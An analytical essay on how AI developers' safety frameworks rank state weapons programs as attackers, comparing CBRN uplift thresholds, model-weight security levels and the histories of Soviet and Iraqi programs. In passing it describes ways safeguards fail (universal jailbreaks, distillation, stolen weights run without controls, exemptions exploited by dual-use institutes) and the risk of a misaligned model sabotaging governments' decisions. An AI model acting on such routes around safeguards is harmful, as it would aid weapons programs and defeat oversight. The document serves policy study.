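# Weaker state weapons programs and AI assistance

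## State weapons programs and the ranking of attackers by skill

In a state weapons program, a government funds and protects an organised effort to build weapons. The programs that cause the most alarm abroad are those for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, or for the missiles that could carry them. Their results vary enormously. After spending years and large sums on the same kind of weapon, one government can have an arsenal while another has laboratories but no working weapon.

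State biological weapons programs have varied widely in capability. Cross and Carus (2025), in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, count only about two dozen countries that have had such a program since the start of the twentieth century. The Soviet program employed tens of thousands of people, ran for more than six decades and probably developed effective munitions. Most of the others had fewer than 100 staff and never possessed an effective weapon.

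State weapons programs have long varied in capability, which matters to the companies that build the most capable AI models because they worry that someone will use a model to make such weapons. Their safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and how they will respond, are usually based on a ranking of possible attackers by skill and resources, with the lone beginner at the bottom and "the state" at the top. This ranking puts the Soviet complex at the same level as an office of forty people with a secret budget.

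### Uplift and baseline

Uplift is what an actor can achieve with an AI system beyond what the same actor could achieve without it. The baseline is the people, tools and information the actor already has.

To use baking as an example, a home cook with a cookbook and a search engine can bake a decent loaf but not a croissant. If a chatbot then talks her through making a good croissant, that is uplift, whereas the loaf is part of her baseline because she could already bake it. A pastry chef with twenty years' experience gains nothing from the same conversation, and neither does someone without an oven. A hotel might have good ovens and cookery graduates but still have produced flat croissants for a year. Whether the chatbot helps the hotel depends on why they are flat. If a good explanation would fix the problem, the hotel could gain more than anyone, since it has everything else in place.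 If the cooks lack practice, or a manager keeps moving them to other duties, it will gain very little.

Researchers measure uplift by comparing people who have a model with similar people who do not. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, compared non-experts who had a model with non-experts who had an ordinary search engine. Both groups planned an attack on paper, and specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The baseline is what the public can find for itself, which is about right for a lone beginner. A government's baseline also includes its own scientists, its classified files and whatever it can buy or steal abroad, so a result measured against a search engine may overstate what a state would gain. It may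 also miss gains that only a well-equipped laboratory could use.

The baseline can also move over time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes two approaches in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). A developer can fix the baseline at a date, such as 2023, and measure every later model against it. Or it can measure what its new model adds to everything else already available, including other companies' models. The second approach allows what the Forum calls "risk creep," in which each model adds too little risk to raise an alarm but the total keeps growing. A weapons program that runs for ten years benefits from all of these additions, so the fixed baseline is more informative for assessing it.

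### The ladder and its top rung

The most explicit ranking of attackers comes from computer security. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, uses a five-step scale from an earlier RAND report, where it was designed for the theft of AI models. Each step gives the approximate upper limits of an operation.

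| Step | People | Time | Budget | Who typically works at this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist organisations |
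| 4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| 5 | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, on their highest priorities |

This ranking has two levels for states, and the higher level has a hundred times the budget of the lower. It classifies operations, while most such rankings classify actors, so the same government can run a routine operation at the fourth level and a high-priority one at the fifth.

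Discussions of CBRN weapons usually use a simpler ranking. A common version starts with a novice who has some science education, followed by an expert-backed team (trained specialists with moderate resources) and then a state. The state is often the standard against which the others are measured. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers concentrate on cases where AI could give less-resourced actors abilities that only a few well-resourced ones had before. On this view, the aim is to keep other actors from reaching a state's abilities, so there is no need to assess how capable any particular state is.

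There are sound reasons to rank states high in skill. A government can pay for years of work without results. It owns laboratories and proving grounds, or can build them, and it can order scientists to take part. It also has what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call legal cover, which private plotters lack. The specialists in the Amazon study had to estimate how likely security forces were to stop a plot at each stage. A state program doesn't face that risk at home, since the security forces guard it, but it does face export controls, foreign intelligence, sanctions and sometimes bombing from abroad.

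These are all advantages in resources, though, and resources are not the same as competence. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) separates the two by scoring an attacker on six attributes: skill with AI, prior knowledge of the weapon field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The top scores have no upper limit. They cover any institution with 100 or more members, any budget of $10 million or more, and any period longer than six months. A program that barely meets these thresholds therefore scores the same on organisation, money and time as one a thousand times its size.

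Most state biological programs had fewer than 100 people, so most would fall below the scheme's highest level for headcount. A rich program could score even lower on prior knowledge. Zhang borrows a distinction between novices, "sub-experts" and experts from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons programs. Sub-experts have advanced theoretical training in a relevant discipline but have never developed a weapon, and a government can hire many of them. Six separate scores would show when a program has ample money but little experience, which a single ranking hides.

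Testers have mostly not studied this combination. Gupta and colleagues excluded medium- and high-skill participants partly because such people can already plan an attack, so including them would mix old ability with new and inflate the measured effect. Their other reason was that most frameworks focus on whether a model newly enables people who posed no credible threat before. The first reason is weak, because a control group of equally skilled people would let testers subtract the old ability. The second describes the frameworks fairly but leaves open whether they should also cover people who have the training and still cannot succeed.

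### From decision to test

Building a weapon takes a series of different tasks, and a program can be good at some and very bad at others. The order below is rough because people return to research after testing, and buying goes on throughout.

| Stage | What happens | What it depends on most |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Leaders or their advisers settle on a weapon and a purpose | Organisation |
| Recruitment | The program finds specialists and keeps them | Organisation, money |
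| Research | Staff choose an approach and learn how it behaves | Information, then practice |
| Procurement | The program obtains materials and equipment, often against export controls | Materials, trade contacts |
| Production | Staff move from laboratory amounts to useful quantities | Practice, plant |
| Weaponisation | Engineers turn the product into something that survives storage and release | Practice, specialised information |
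| Delivery | Engineers match the weapon to a missile, aircraft or other carrier, and a service learns to use it | Engineering practice, organisation |
| Testing | The program tries out parts and then the whole, and corrects what fails | Sites, materials, time |

Written information is most useful in the research stage, so that is where we would expect a language model to help. Information also helps in the other stages, such as when someone has to find a supplier, read a manual or work out why a batch failed. But a state that gets advice on procurement still has to obtain the goods, and in a nuclear program the scarce item is usually the fissile material. The Amazon study reflects this, since participants in its nuclear exercise had to plan how to acquire and smuggle material but not how to build a bomb.

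Turning written instructions into a finished product takes tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain through practice and personal teaching and that written instructions do not fully convey. The blog post *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) finds it in the small decisions and troubleshooting involved in carrying out a protocol at the bench. Zhang follows the sociologist Harry Collins in dividing it into three forms. "Weak" tacit knowledge could be written down but has not been, somatic knowledge is physical skill of hand and eye, and communal knowledge is shared by a group that has worked together long enough to acquire it. A model might plausibly supply much of the weak kind, but it is much harder to see how it would supply the communal kind, which a program loses when its team breaks up.

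The first stage deserves more attention than it gets. Cross and Carus recount that influential scientific advisers pushed for the creation of several biological programs, seldom with a developed military reason. Some programs looked for a purpose only after they had started. Such a program has no customer who can say what the weapon must do, and its troubles begin well before any technical problem arises.

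Cross and Carus also quote researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, who expect AI's usefulness to vary with the stage, the actor, and the actor's existing capabilities and "absorptive capacity". Absorptive capacity is the ability to take in and use outside knowledge. The researchers call the move into the physical world "a significant pinch point" because designs still need repeated real-world testing. This is a judgment about how weapons work proceeds, and no experiment on state programs supports it.

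### Advanced and struggling programs

An advanced program is a state program that has produced working weapons of the kind in question and still has the staff and plants to make them. A struggling program has money and official backing but has stalled, failed or remained far from a working weapon.

The second half of the first definition matters because skills are lost over time. The United States once had one of the only two biological programs known to have developed the means to spread agents on a large scale, and closed it by the end of the 1960s. A government that wanted to restart such a program today would have archives and money but very few people who had done the work.

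A program can be small because its aims are small, so "struggling" does not describe every small program. According to Cross and Carus, most biological programs since the Second World War belonged to intelligence and security services and concentrated on assassination. A service that wanted a poison for a single victim and got one did not fail, even though it never came near a battlefield weapon. The programs with "fewer than 100 staff and no effective weapons" therefore cannot all be counted as failures. Some struggled, but others had modest aims or stopped when a regime fell.

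The labels "strong" and "weak" apply to weapons programs rather than countries. In the 1980s, Iraq made and used chemical weapons, but its nuclear project never produced a bomb. France, Britain and the United States gave up biological weapons and relied on nuclear ones for deterrence, so each has an advanced program in one field and none in the other. Calling any of these countries "a strong state" or "a weak state" would be misleading about at least one field, and therefore about what an AI model might add there.

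Outsiders often misjudge how strong a state weapons program is while it is still running. In the Second World War, Allied intelligence overestimated Germany's biological weapons capability and largely missed the extent of Japan's program. American analysts later greatly underestimated the Soviet program. Efforts to sort today's programs into strong and weak are likely to contain errors of about that size.

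### Cases on the border

News coverage tends to group state weapons programs with the groups that states support. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), reporting on a RAND study, describes AI as widening the range of possible makers of biological weapons "from lone wolves to state-backed actors". "State-backed" can mean a ministry's own laboratory or a militia that receives supplies from a friendly government, and these start with quite different levels of capability.

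Whether a sponsored armed group has a weapons program depends on what its sponsor supplies. A group that receives only finished weapons has an arsenal but no program, while one that receives parts, drawings and instructors has a program of a kind. The instructors are part of that group's baseline, so a model that only repeats their lessons adds nothing. Zhang distinguishes infrastructure that an attacker owns from infrastructure to which someone else can cut off access. A sponsored group's laboratories and supplies are often of the second kind, which makes the arrangement fragile. A model could help such a group most when the sponsor withdraws its support.

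De facto authorities govern territory without being widely recognized as its government. The Houthi movement, which seized Yemen's capital in 2014, is the most relevant case for what developers have observed. Like a state, such an authority can tax, conscript and protect a workshop from raids, because it controls the police. But it has a much harder time buying equipment openly or sending students to foreign universities, so in recruitment and procurement it is closer to an armed group. Its access to people and goods matters far more for uplift than its legal status.

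Institutes that do both civilian and military work raise a different difficulty, because the same staff and equipment can serve either. Cross and Carus stress that biological weapons research looks almost exactly like legitimate biology. Only the weapons effort counts as part of the program, but the program's baseline capability also depends on the trained people, instruments and experimental practice on the institute's civilian side. To an AI company, a question from such an institute looks like any scientist's question about science.

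There is disagreement over which state weapons programs would gain most from AI. Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026), in *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, warn that AI could enable more sophisticated weapons for states and non-state actors, which leaves open which states would benefit. One view holds that states gain little from a model because they already have experts and secret information, and that a company's safeguards could not stop them anyway. A second view accepts that weak programs could in principle gain a great deal, but holds that AI cannot supply the materials, hands-on skill and competent management they lack. A third view holds that struggling programs stand to gain more than anyone, because they already have laboratories, staff and protection but lack know-how that a model might provide.

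## Where AI safety frameworks place state actors

When an AI company sets a capability threshold for weapons (the level of model ability at which it calls for stronger protections), it normally describes whom the model might help. Most current texts describe a beginner, a scientist or a small team, and do not mention governments. Companies do mention governments when they discuss hackers who might steal a model, and there RAND's scale sorts them into two grades. The claim that frameworks group all states together at the top therefore has some basis in the rules on theft, but most companies' weapons thresholds have no category for states.

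### Who appears in the weapons thresholds

Twelve companies had published a safety framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The table below covers six of them. The rows for Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft follow the wording that METR quoted. Anthropic's row follows version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026. OpenAI's row follows its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) still called the foundation of its approach in May 2026. "Implied" means that a state program could fit the description although the company does not mention states.

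| Company | What the model must be able to do | Whom it helps | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Non-novel weapons: significantly help make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential | People with basic technical backgrounds | Absent |
| | Novel weapons: replace the scarce expertise needed to develop new ones | A well-resourced team | Implied |
| OpenAI | High: give meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Novices with basic relevant training | Absent |
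| | Critical: enable a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete the whole production cycle without people | An expert, or nobody | Implied |
| Google DeepMind | Uplift level 1: add to expected harm "at severe scale" | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Implied |
| Meta | Outcome 1: spread known medium-impact weapons | Small cells with low or moderate skill | Absent |
| | Outcome 2: spread high-impact biological weapons equivalent to known ones | Well-resourced, highly skilled groups | Implied |
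| | Outcome 3: speed up high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities | A group with extensive resources | Implied |
| xAI | Answer 1 in 20 or more restricted biology and chemistry questions on an internal test | Nobody in particular | Absent |
| Microsoft | High: meaningful uplift towards a novel CBRN threat, or towards a known one | An expert for the novel threat, a medium-skilled person for the known one | Implied |
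| | Critical: meaningful uplift towards a highly dangerous novel threat, or much lower barriers to a known one | An expert for the novel threat, a low-skilled person for the known one | Implied |

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares the safety frameworks of its six member companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and finds that they use slight variations on one core threshold. The threshold is whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with what other resources allow. The Forum calls this "non-expert uplift" and reports full consensus only on the importance of measuring help to low-skilled actors.

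Some members also worried about highly skilled people, whom the Forum pictured working in small groups or in "moderately-resourced state programs." A footnote attributes this concern to Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but none of the three mentions a state program in the thresholds that the Forum reprints. Only Anthropic's do, and the footnote omits Anthropic. The Forum evidently took "expert" to include government scientists, so it is reasonable to read thresholds that refer to experts as implicitly covering states. However, a company that reads its own threshold more narrowly would not be violating it.

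The Forum also warned that information alone may not be enough to create a biological threat, because people still need a laboratory and dangerous materials. It therefore advised companies to use the threshold mainly to decide when to assess a model further or add safeguards. This caution is sensible for beginners but applies less to a state program, which usually already has a laboratory.

Meta's framework comes closest to describing a struggling state program. In one of its scenarios, a well-resourced group of highly skilled people becomes able to procure a high-impact biological agent, not necessarily a new one, and scale up its production. A government laboratory that had staff and money but had never produced more than small quantities would fit this scenario almost perfectly.

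Google DeepMind's wording leaves unclear whether its threshold covers states. In May 2025 the Forum quoted the threshold as referring to "a low-resourced actor," and by December the wording had become "low to medium resourced actors." The newer wording covers actors with more resources, but whether that includes a state depends on what the state is compared with. A biological program with fifty staff is much smaller than the Soviet program was, but much larger than a terrorist cell.

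### Experts working on known weapons

Several companies treat help to a beginner as serious when the weapon is already known, but treat help to an expert as serious only when the weapon is new. A struggling state program trying to copy a weapon that other governments have had for decades fits neither case, because its staff are trained and the weapon is not new.

OpenAI's texts show the gap most clearly. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, has three tiers for CBRN risk. Tier 2 covers help for novices with known threats, while Tier 3 covers help for experts with highly dangerous novel threats, or a model that does all the work itself. Help for experts with known threats has no tier of its own. The closest is Tier 1, the lowest, which includes both models that offer minimal advantage over a search engine and a model that "provides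 minor uplift or lowers barriers to experts." OpenAI does not explain what happens when the lowered barrier is the one that has kept a government from building a working weapon.

Microsoft's framework covers this case, but only at Medium. In the thresholds that METR quotes, that level includes a model that gives some assistance towards a known threat to an expert with a relevant doctorate. Every model that triggers Microsoft's first round of checks gets baseline security, but the more robust measures begin at High.

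This gap may matter less in practice than on paper. A threshold determines when protections begin, but those protections then apply to everyone. If a company concludes that its model could guide a biology student through making a known weapon, it will train the model to refuse such requests and run classifiers (smaller programs that scan conversations for dangerous content) to catch what gets through. Those classifiers block a ministry's chemist as well as the student. A model that can teach a beginner can probably help a specialist too, so models may well reach the threshold for beginners first.

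That defence works best where beginners and specialists need the same information, which they often don't. A team that has already made small quantities has questions about larger quantities or storage that a beginner never reaches, and a test built around beginners may not include them. The required strength of the protections also depends on which attackers the company plans for. For non-novel weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers show that "individual users and relatively small teams" will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This standard does not require a developer's controls to withstand a government that can assign full-time staff to getting past them.

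### How Anthropic's wording changed

Anthropic is the only one of the six companies that has ever included state programs in a weapons threshold, at least in the versions that METR and the Forum quote. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 31 March 2025, had two CBRN thresholds. CBRN-3 was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them. CBRN-4 was the ability to substantially boost the weapons work of "moderately resourced state programs" with expert teams. CBRN-4, which Anthropic (2026) lists in its online version history as an addition in version 2.1, lasted just under eleven months.

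| Version | In force from | Whom the model helps | What it helps them make |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | "Moderately resourced state programs (with relevant expert teams)" | CBRN weapons, new or existing |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Threat actors, for example "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | Chemical or biological weapons that could do damage far beyond COVID-19 |
| 3.3, unchanged in 3.4 | 26 May 2026 | "A well-resourced team" | Novel chemical or biological weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19 |

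The CBRN-4 threshold fit struggling state programs unusually well. Anthropic's examples of how a model might cross it were designing novel weapons, substantially accelerating existing processes, and dramatically reducing technical barriers. A stalled program would want the last two, and neither requires a new weapon. With the phrase "moderately resourced," Anthropic also separated middling states from the richest ones, which no other company in the table had done.

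Version 2.1 tied each capability threshold to an AI Safety Level (ASL), a package of measures for deploying a model and protecting it from theft. A model that crossed CBRN-3 needed the ASL-3 package, which dealt with misuse and theft by "non-state adversaries." Anthropic then had to assess the model further to confirm that it did not need ASL-4. While CBRN-4 was in force, this meant assessing whether each such model could substantially help a state program. Anthropic expected a model above CBRN-4 to need the ASL-4 package, including protection against theft by states, but had not yet worked out the details.

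Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company described as a comprehensive rewrite, no longer mentions state programs in its weapons thresholds. It refers instead to "threat actors" and gives an expert-backed team as the example. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published under the new version in February, uses nearly the same phrase: "moderately resourced threat actors (including, for example, expert-backed teams)."

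Read on its own, the new description of the attacker is broader than the old one. It still covers state programs, including weak ones, but it also covers terrorist groups with a few good scientists, which CBRN-4 left out.

Weaker states fall outside the version 3.0 threshold for novel weapons because of the kinds of weapon it covers. CBRN-4 applied to all four kinds of CBRN weapon, while this threshold applies only to chemical and biological weapons that could cause damage on a larger scale than any past event of the kind. Suppose a government has spent ten years failing to make a nerve agent that other countries made in the mid-20th century. A model that removed its main technical obstacle could plausibly have met CBRN-4. Under version 3.0, the model would not come close to the threshold for novel weapons, because the agent is old and far less destructive than a pandemic. It would meet the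 threshold for non-novel weapons only if it could also help people with an undergraduate degree.

Version 3.3 changed the wording again in May 2026. Anthropic now asks whether a model can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The test case is a well-resourced team that uses the model to take a novel weapon from design to release. With only the AI models of 2023, the team would have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A footnote gives the example of a program with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top international programs.

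The team in that footnote could almost be a struggling state program, with money and well-educated young scientists but without the rare person who has done the work before. Zhang would call its staff "sub-experts." Anthropic adds that it has in mind teams that would be realistic for real-world threat actors. Many governments could assemble such a team, so version 3.3 fits weaker states better than version 3.0 did, even though Anthropic did not restore the word "state."

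The threshold also became harder to meet in one respect. Under version 3.0, a model had to "significantly help." Now it has to stand in for a top specialist, and the team has to be able to complete the whole path from design to dissemination. A program that has mastered most of the stages but is stuck at one would gain enormously from a model that solved that problem, yet such a model might fail a test of end-to-end substitution. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record on a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, Anthropic called the new wording a clarification and not a substantive revision. (CB-2 is the company's label for the novel-weapons threshold, and CB-1 for the non-novel one.) That description is hard to reconcile with the two texts, because the damage required fell from "far beyond" COVID-19 to comparable with it, the help required increased,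 and either change could affect whether a particular model meets the threshold.

In version 2.1 of its policy, Anthropic committed not to deploy a model without the safeguards that its thresholds required. Since version 3.0, it has separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry but cannot commit to following alone. Its own plan for novel weapons is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, identify the most worrying routes to such weapons, and share policy recommendations with governments. Security against state hackers is one of the industry-wide recommendations.

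### States as thieves

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's refusals, classifiers or account bans. A state can therefore threaten a company without opening an account. Companies have a separate set of rules for this threat, and those rules do grade states.

The grades come from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the source of the five-step scale of hacking operations described earlier. RAND calls the steps "operational capacity" and pairs each with a security level, from SL1 to SL5. A company at a given level should be able to stop most operations up to the matching step. The difference between SL4 and SL5, the two levels meant for states, is important because a company at SL4 has a reasonable defence against many governments but would probably still fail to stop a determined superpower.

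These levels measure skill at hacking, not at making weapons. A government can have a weak biological program and an excellent hacking unit. If it stole a capable model, it would rank near the top of RAND's scale, but the weapons thresholds would not cover it as a user of that model. It might also have an unusually strong motive to steal one, since it would want the help and could use a stolen model without a company monitoring it.

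For weapons risks, most companies plan for attackers far less capable than that one. Google DeepMind takes its security levels from RAND's framework and, as METR quotes it, recommends only level 2 for a model that reaches its CBRN threshold. On RAND's scale, that means protection against one capable professional working for several weeks. It reserves level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Microsoft protects models in its High category against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats" and promises its strongest measures for Critical. xAI's standard is security that would stop "a motivated non-state actor." At its critical level, Meta limits access to a small number of experts and applies security as far as is feasible and practicable. OpenAI lists practices for its High category, including access management and auditing, but the passages METR quotes do not specify an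 attacker.

Anthropic goes further for novel weapons, recommending security "roughly in line with RAND SL4," so that even well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. The exact level depends on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible system of rules for the industry. The threshold describes an expert-backed team building a weapon, while the recommended security is designed to stop state hackers from stealing the model. The team and the hackers need not be the same people, or even work for the same government.

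Anthropic requires less protection against state actors for less capable models. Its ASL-3 security standard covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and state-sponsored programs that use broad, untargeted techniques, but not more targeted state attacks. In May 2025, version 2.2 of its framework also excluded all employees whom a state has recruited or coerced. Earlier versions had excluded only the highly sophisticated ones. The company argued that the danger at CBRN-3 came from large numbers of people gaining access to a model without safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak (a method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of question) was more likely to cause this than theft.

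The argument for relaxing the rules on model theft holds if the attackers are beginners, because a copy that a government steals and keeps to itself does not arm thousands of amateurs. It does not hold for a state weapons program, which needs only one copy. Anthropic's weapons threshold focused on beginners, so the company could reasonably relax those rules, but that focus also determined how much protection the model got against states.

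G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi, states the opposite approach most plainly. In the text that METR quotes, it reserves its third security level for models "approaching hazardous capabilities that could uplift state programs." Security at that level must resist concerted, state-supported attempts at theft. G42's biological threshold, however, concerns someone with only introductory biology, or the design of novel weapons with much greater potential for damage. G42 mentions state programs as possible beneficiaries only in the chapter on security.

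### States as users and as owners

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has one provision about states as users, under a different heading. If AI could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams, Anthropic recommends that developers argue strongly that their models will not greatly raise any group's chances of causing a catastrophe, even if the group is "backed by top-tier states." The policy lists weapons development among the fields where such acceleration could upset the balance of power. For now, the company tests for this ability only in AI research, because it is easier to measure there and will probably appear there first. A model could therefore become very useful to a government's weapons scientists before the provision applied.

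Of the phrases in these texts, "top-tier states" also comes closest to the single top tier of the usual ranking. It means that the safeguards must withstand even the strongest governments. Safeguards that did so would presumably withstand weaker states too, so a rule about robustness need not mention weaker states separately, but a rule about uplift would need to, because weaker programs may gain more from AI assistance than stronger ones.

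Governments are also customers. In its February report, Anthropic expected major governments to use Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, and examined the danger that a misaligned model might sabotage their decisions. Anthropic also lets vetted users apply for exemptions from its classifiers, because some legitimate biologists need them. A public institute with real civilian research would be a natural applicant, and if it also did weapons work, a reviewer would see only the civilian research.

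A state might also train its own model or download an open-weight one, whose developer has published the parameters. Company frameworks barely apply to such a state, since each company can make rules only for its own products. A partial exception is that xAI guards against distillation, in which someone collects a model's outputs on a large scale and uses them to train a cheaper imitation. If this succeeds, they get much of the model's ability without stealing the weights, and no safeguard applies afterwards.

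Anthropic recommends that developers under a credible industry-wide safety regime, which does not yet exist, should not have to treat one another as threats to their model weights. A government that accepted such a regime would no longer be listed as an attacker, however skilled it was. A state's position would depend partly on its conduct, as it does in Anthropic's advice on securing models that could help with novel weapons.

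### What European and Californian rules require

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its risk list, as METR quotes it, includes significantly lowering barriers for "malicious actors" and significantly increasing the potential impact of an attack. The first is the familiar concern about beginners, but the second could apply just as easily to a capable government. The list does not restrict "malicious actors" to private persons.

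Commitment 6 of the Code requires adequate protection against theft without ranking attackers. Under Measure 6.1, each company must set a "Security Goal" and specify which attackers it intends to keep out. These must include insiders, non-state outside attackers, and any other attackers the company expects given what its models can do. State hackers fall into the last category, so a company that expects them must plan for them. The Code leaves the first judgment about whether to expect them to the company.

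California's Senate Bill 53 defines catastrophic risk partly by "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, where a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The definition does not depend on who receives the assistance, so it covers help to a stalled government program as well as to a student. However, the law leaves companies to write their own thresholds, and the focus on beginners returns there.

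### Stated and unstated exclusions

A company can exclude states explicitly or by choosing a threshold that doesn't cover them. Anthropic explicitly excluded state-compromised insiders and gave its reasons, which others can dispute. xAI also states the limit explicitly, with its "non-state actor" standard. OpenAI, by contrast, defines its High threshold by what a novice can do and makes no claim about governments. It may believe that governments would gain little or that its safeguards could not stop them, or it may have started with the most numerous group.

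The unstated kind also affects testing. A company that picks beginners as its reference group will recruit beginners for its studies and have no results for anyone else. In February Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help "already well-resourced actors" to produce novel weapons. That judgment does not cover what the model could do for a government still struggling to produce old ones.

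Some frameworks exclude states by leaving out certain weapons. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case, because only governments have ever built them. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its thresholds, and Meta's thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists nuclear and radiological threats as a "research category," which has no High or Critical level. OpenAI explains that much of the expertise is classified, that fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to get, and that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. The ability it wants to study includes significantly accelerating the development of a nuclear threat "while remaining undetected," which describes a secret state program better than any of OpenAI's actual thresholds do.

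## The gap between strong and weak biological and chemical programs

The Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and Syria all gave their weapons programs money, trained scientists and official protection, but the results were very different. The table below gives Iraq two rows because its chemical program was so far ahead of its biological one. Governments rarely publish budgets for secret weapons programs, so the figures for staff and money are incomplete.

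| Program | Years | Staff and money | Help from abroad | What it produced | Where it stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, biological | Late 1920s to at least 1992 | Tens of thousands of people | Mostly its own work | Probably effective munitions, and the means to spread agents on a large scale | No clear doctrine for battlefield use |
| Iraq, chemical | 1970s to 1991 | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Equipment and materials from foreign companies | Weapons that the army used on a large scale | War and UN inspections ended it |
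| Iraq, biological | 1970s to 1991, in earnest from the mid-1980s | Tens of millions of dollars | Equipment and supplies from abroad | Some filled bombs and missile warheads | Still crude when war came in 1991 |
| South Africa, Project Coast (both kinds) | 1981 to the mid-1990s | Front companies under an army doctor; spending disputed | Purchases and contacts abroad, extent disputed | Irritants, and poisons for covert killing | No known battlefield biological weapon |
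| Syria, chemical | 1970s or 1980s to 2024, partly dismantled from 2013 | Secret | Imported materials and equipment | About 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals | Diplomatic pressure, not technical failure, cost it most of its stock |

### The Soviet complex

The Soviet biological weapons program had a military half, run by the Ministry of Defence in its own secret institutes, and a nominally civilian half, run from the 1970s by an organisation called Biopreparat. Biopreparat's research centres and factories also did ordinary pharmaceutical work, and it brought modern molecular biology into a program that had largely lacked it. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, in 1975 but kept expanding the program in secret.

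According to Cross and Carus, large programs rarely keep stockpiles and rely instead on factories that can make and fill weapons when needed. A large staff helps make this possible, but the arrangement suits only a government whose staff can already produce weapons reliably on demand. A small program still trying to make its first usable batch has no reliable production to mobilise.

The Soviet biological weapons program was the strongest on record, but its scale did not solve every problem. Its engineers struggled to move production from one Soviet plant to another, even with the documents in hand. Evidence of a Soviet doctrine for biological warfare is so sparse that Cross and Carus question whether the military ever had one for the battlefield. The program may have shared a weakness with much smaller ones, which is that nobody had decided what the weapons were for.

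### Iraq's two programs

Iraq allows the closest comparison, because the same government ran both programs in the same decade. Both are also unusually well documented. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the UN Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy the country's banned weapons. UNMOVIC replaced it at the end of the 1990s and later compiled the inspectors' findings.

Iraq's chemical program was still young when the war with Iran began in 1980, and the army wanted weapons it could use within months. It used them against Iranian troops and later against Kurdish civilians. Their quality was uneven, but the army was at war and cared more about quantity. Its commanders could also see which weapons worked, and few weapons programs get that kind of feedback.

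Iraq's biological program was the last of its unconventional weapons programs to take shape, starting only after Iraq had deployed chemical weapons and made progress in modifying foreign missiles. UNMOVIC's *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* (2005) describes it as the most covert of these programs and much smaller than the chemical and missile programs. UNMOVIC estimates that it probably cost tens of millions of dollars, compared with hundreds of millions each for the chemical and missile programs.

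Iraq's biological program also had a poor start. Iraqi scientists did general research in the 1970s, but their first institute closed at the end of the decade having achieved little. Work resumed in earnest in the mid-1980s at Al Muthanna, the chemical program's main site. It later moved to a laboratory at Salman Pak, and from 1988 to a dedicated plant at Al Hakam. The program also used a civilian factory for livestock vaccines. Shortly before the 1991 war, Iraq filled some bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. It never used them, and it is doubtful how well they would have worked.

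One explanation for the gap in Iraq is that the chemical program had more money, an earlier start and an army waiting to use its weapons. Another is that the two kinds of weapon require different skills. Making chemical weapons is similar in many ways to ordinary industrial chemistry, whereas a biological program has to keep its agents effective through growth, storage and release. Both explanations are probably right, but one country's experience is not enough to tell how much each contributed.

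The biological program also had some success. It went from a fresh start to filled munitions in about five years, partly because it could borrow premises and munition designs from the chemical program. With a few more years of peace, it might have developed much better weapons. By the definitions used here, it sits at the upper edge of the struggling programs, while the same country's chemical program counts as advanced.

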